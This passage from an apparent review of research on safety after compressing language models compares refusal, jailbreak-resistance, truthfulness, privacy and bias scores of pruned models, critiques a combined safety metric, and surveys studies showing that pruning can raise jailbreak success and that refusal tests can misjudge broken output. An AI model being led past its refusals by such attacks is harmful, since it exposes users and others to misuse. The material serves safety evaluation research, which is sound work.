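| Refusal of misuse | 87.0 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| XSTest (avoiding needless refusals) | 57.0 | 66.5 | 63.0 |
| Combined safety retention | – | 86% | 84% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 50.9 | 21.0 | 14.2 |
| Privacy awareness, ordinary prompts | 65.4 | 26.4 | 17.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs (lower is better) | 4.6 | 29.4 | 44.1 |

The combined safety figure has the same weakness as the balanced score. It averages the retentions of the first three tests without a cap, so a retention of 1.17 on XSTest partly offsets one of 0.41 on misuse. A model that refuses less of everything would have this combination of high retention on XSTest and low retention on misuse.

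von Rad and colleagues conclude that distillation after such a large cut does not reliably restore the original's behaviour. The comparison can't support this for safety. As noted earlier, the shortened model that NVIDIA released had no instruction training, and the narrowed one is probably in the same position. The Llama they are measured against had been trained to refuse. Their low misuse scores may just mean that nobody had taught these models to refuse, and the nearly identical result for the narrowed model, which kept all its blocks, also suggests that missing blocks are not the main cause. Models without instruction training may do badly on truthfulness and privacy too, because they don't answer in the expected form.

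The jailbreak row deserves little weight. The automatic judge agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The value 86.97 also appears three times among the unpruned scores, for Llama on both misuse and jailbreaks and for Qwen2.5-7B on jailbreaks, which suggests a copying error.

Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found no relation between retained performance and retained safety (rank correlation −0.04). Combinations that retained more performance did tend to retain more truthfulness. Only one of the 17 involved removing whole blocks, so these findings mostly concern other compression methods.

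Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Dhoka and colleagues include it as a secondary measure on MMLU. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, studied it in more detail for a partial form of block removal, deleting up to 16 attention parts from five models and keeping the feed-forward parts. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

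$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{l=1}^{10} \frac{n_l}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_l - \text{conf}_l\right|$$

where $n_l$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $l$, and $\text{acc}_l$ and $\text{conf}_l$ are their accuracy and average confidence. If a model is 80% sure of a group of answers and gets 60% of them right, that bin contributes an error of 0.2, weighted by its size. Calibration often got worse, and it sometimes changed considerably while accuracy stayed steady. They did not retrain the models, so their results can't show whether healing repairs calibration.

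### Evidence from other kinds of compression

Most research on safety after compression concerns quantization or the zeroing of individual weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, excluded structured pruning because it usually needs retraining. These results don't establish how much safety returns after block removal, but they show where a measurement may go wrong.

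Toxicity scores can improve because a model is broken. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, zeroed up to 60% of the weights of Llama-2 models and of Tülu-2, a version trained to follow instructions. With the crudest method, which removes the smallest weights, toxicity fell almost to zero because the output was no longer language. A phrase-matching refusal test would have counted the same nonsense as compliance, so a damaged model can score as safe on one test and unsafe on the other.

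Social bias in multiple-choice answers, by contrast, stayed level or grew as accuracy fell under the other pruning methods. Instruction training brought the uncompressed 13B model's toxicity close to zero, but the model's score on one measure of bias rose from 7.2 to 8.4, where higher means more biased. A healing run on ordinary instructions might therefore make a model's language less toxic but leave its biases in place. Nobody seems to have tested this after block removal.

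Testing with plain harmful prompts can also miss damage that an attacker would find. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) zeroed half the weights of Llama-2-7B's chat version, using ordinary instructions to decide which weights mattered. The share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse rose only from 16% to 17%. When the prompts included text designed to defeat refusals, zeroing the weights raised the share from 9% to 24%. That share rose only to 13% when they used harmful prompts and refusals to choose the weights instead. Dhoka and colleagues used no such attacks, so their healed models may be easier to manipulate than the refusal rates suggest.

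Some of these losses may be repairable without general retraining. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) restores selected neurons in pruned models that process images and text, and recovers over 27% of the lost safety in many cases and over 14% in the worst. The method depends on finding a few parts that matter more than the rest, which may not always be possible. In a heavily pruned model tested in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, disabling 30 supposedly safety-critical components left a coherent refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after disabling 30 random ones. Restoring neurons may be harder still after block removal, because they may have been in a removed block.
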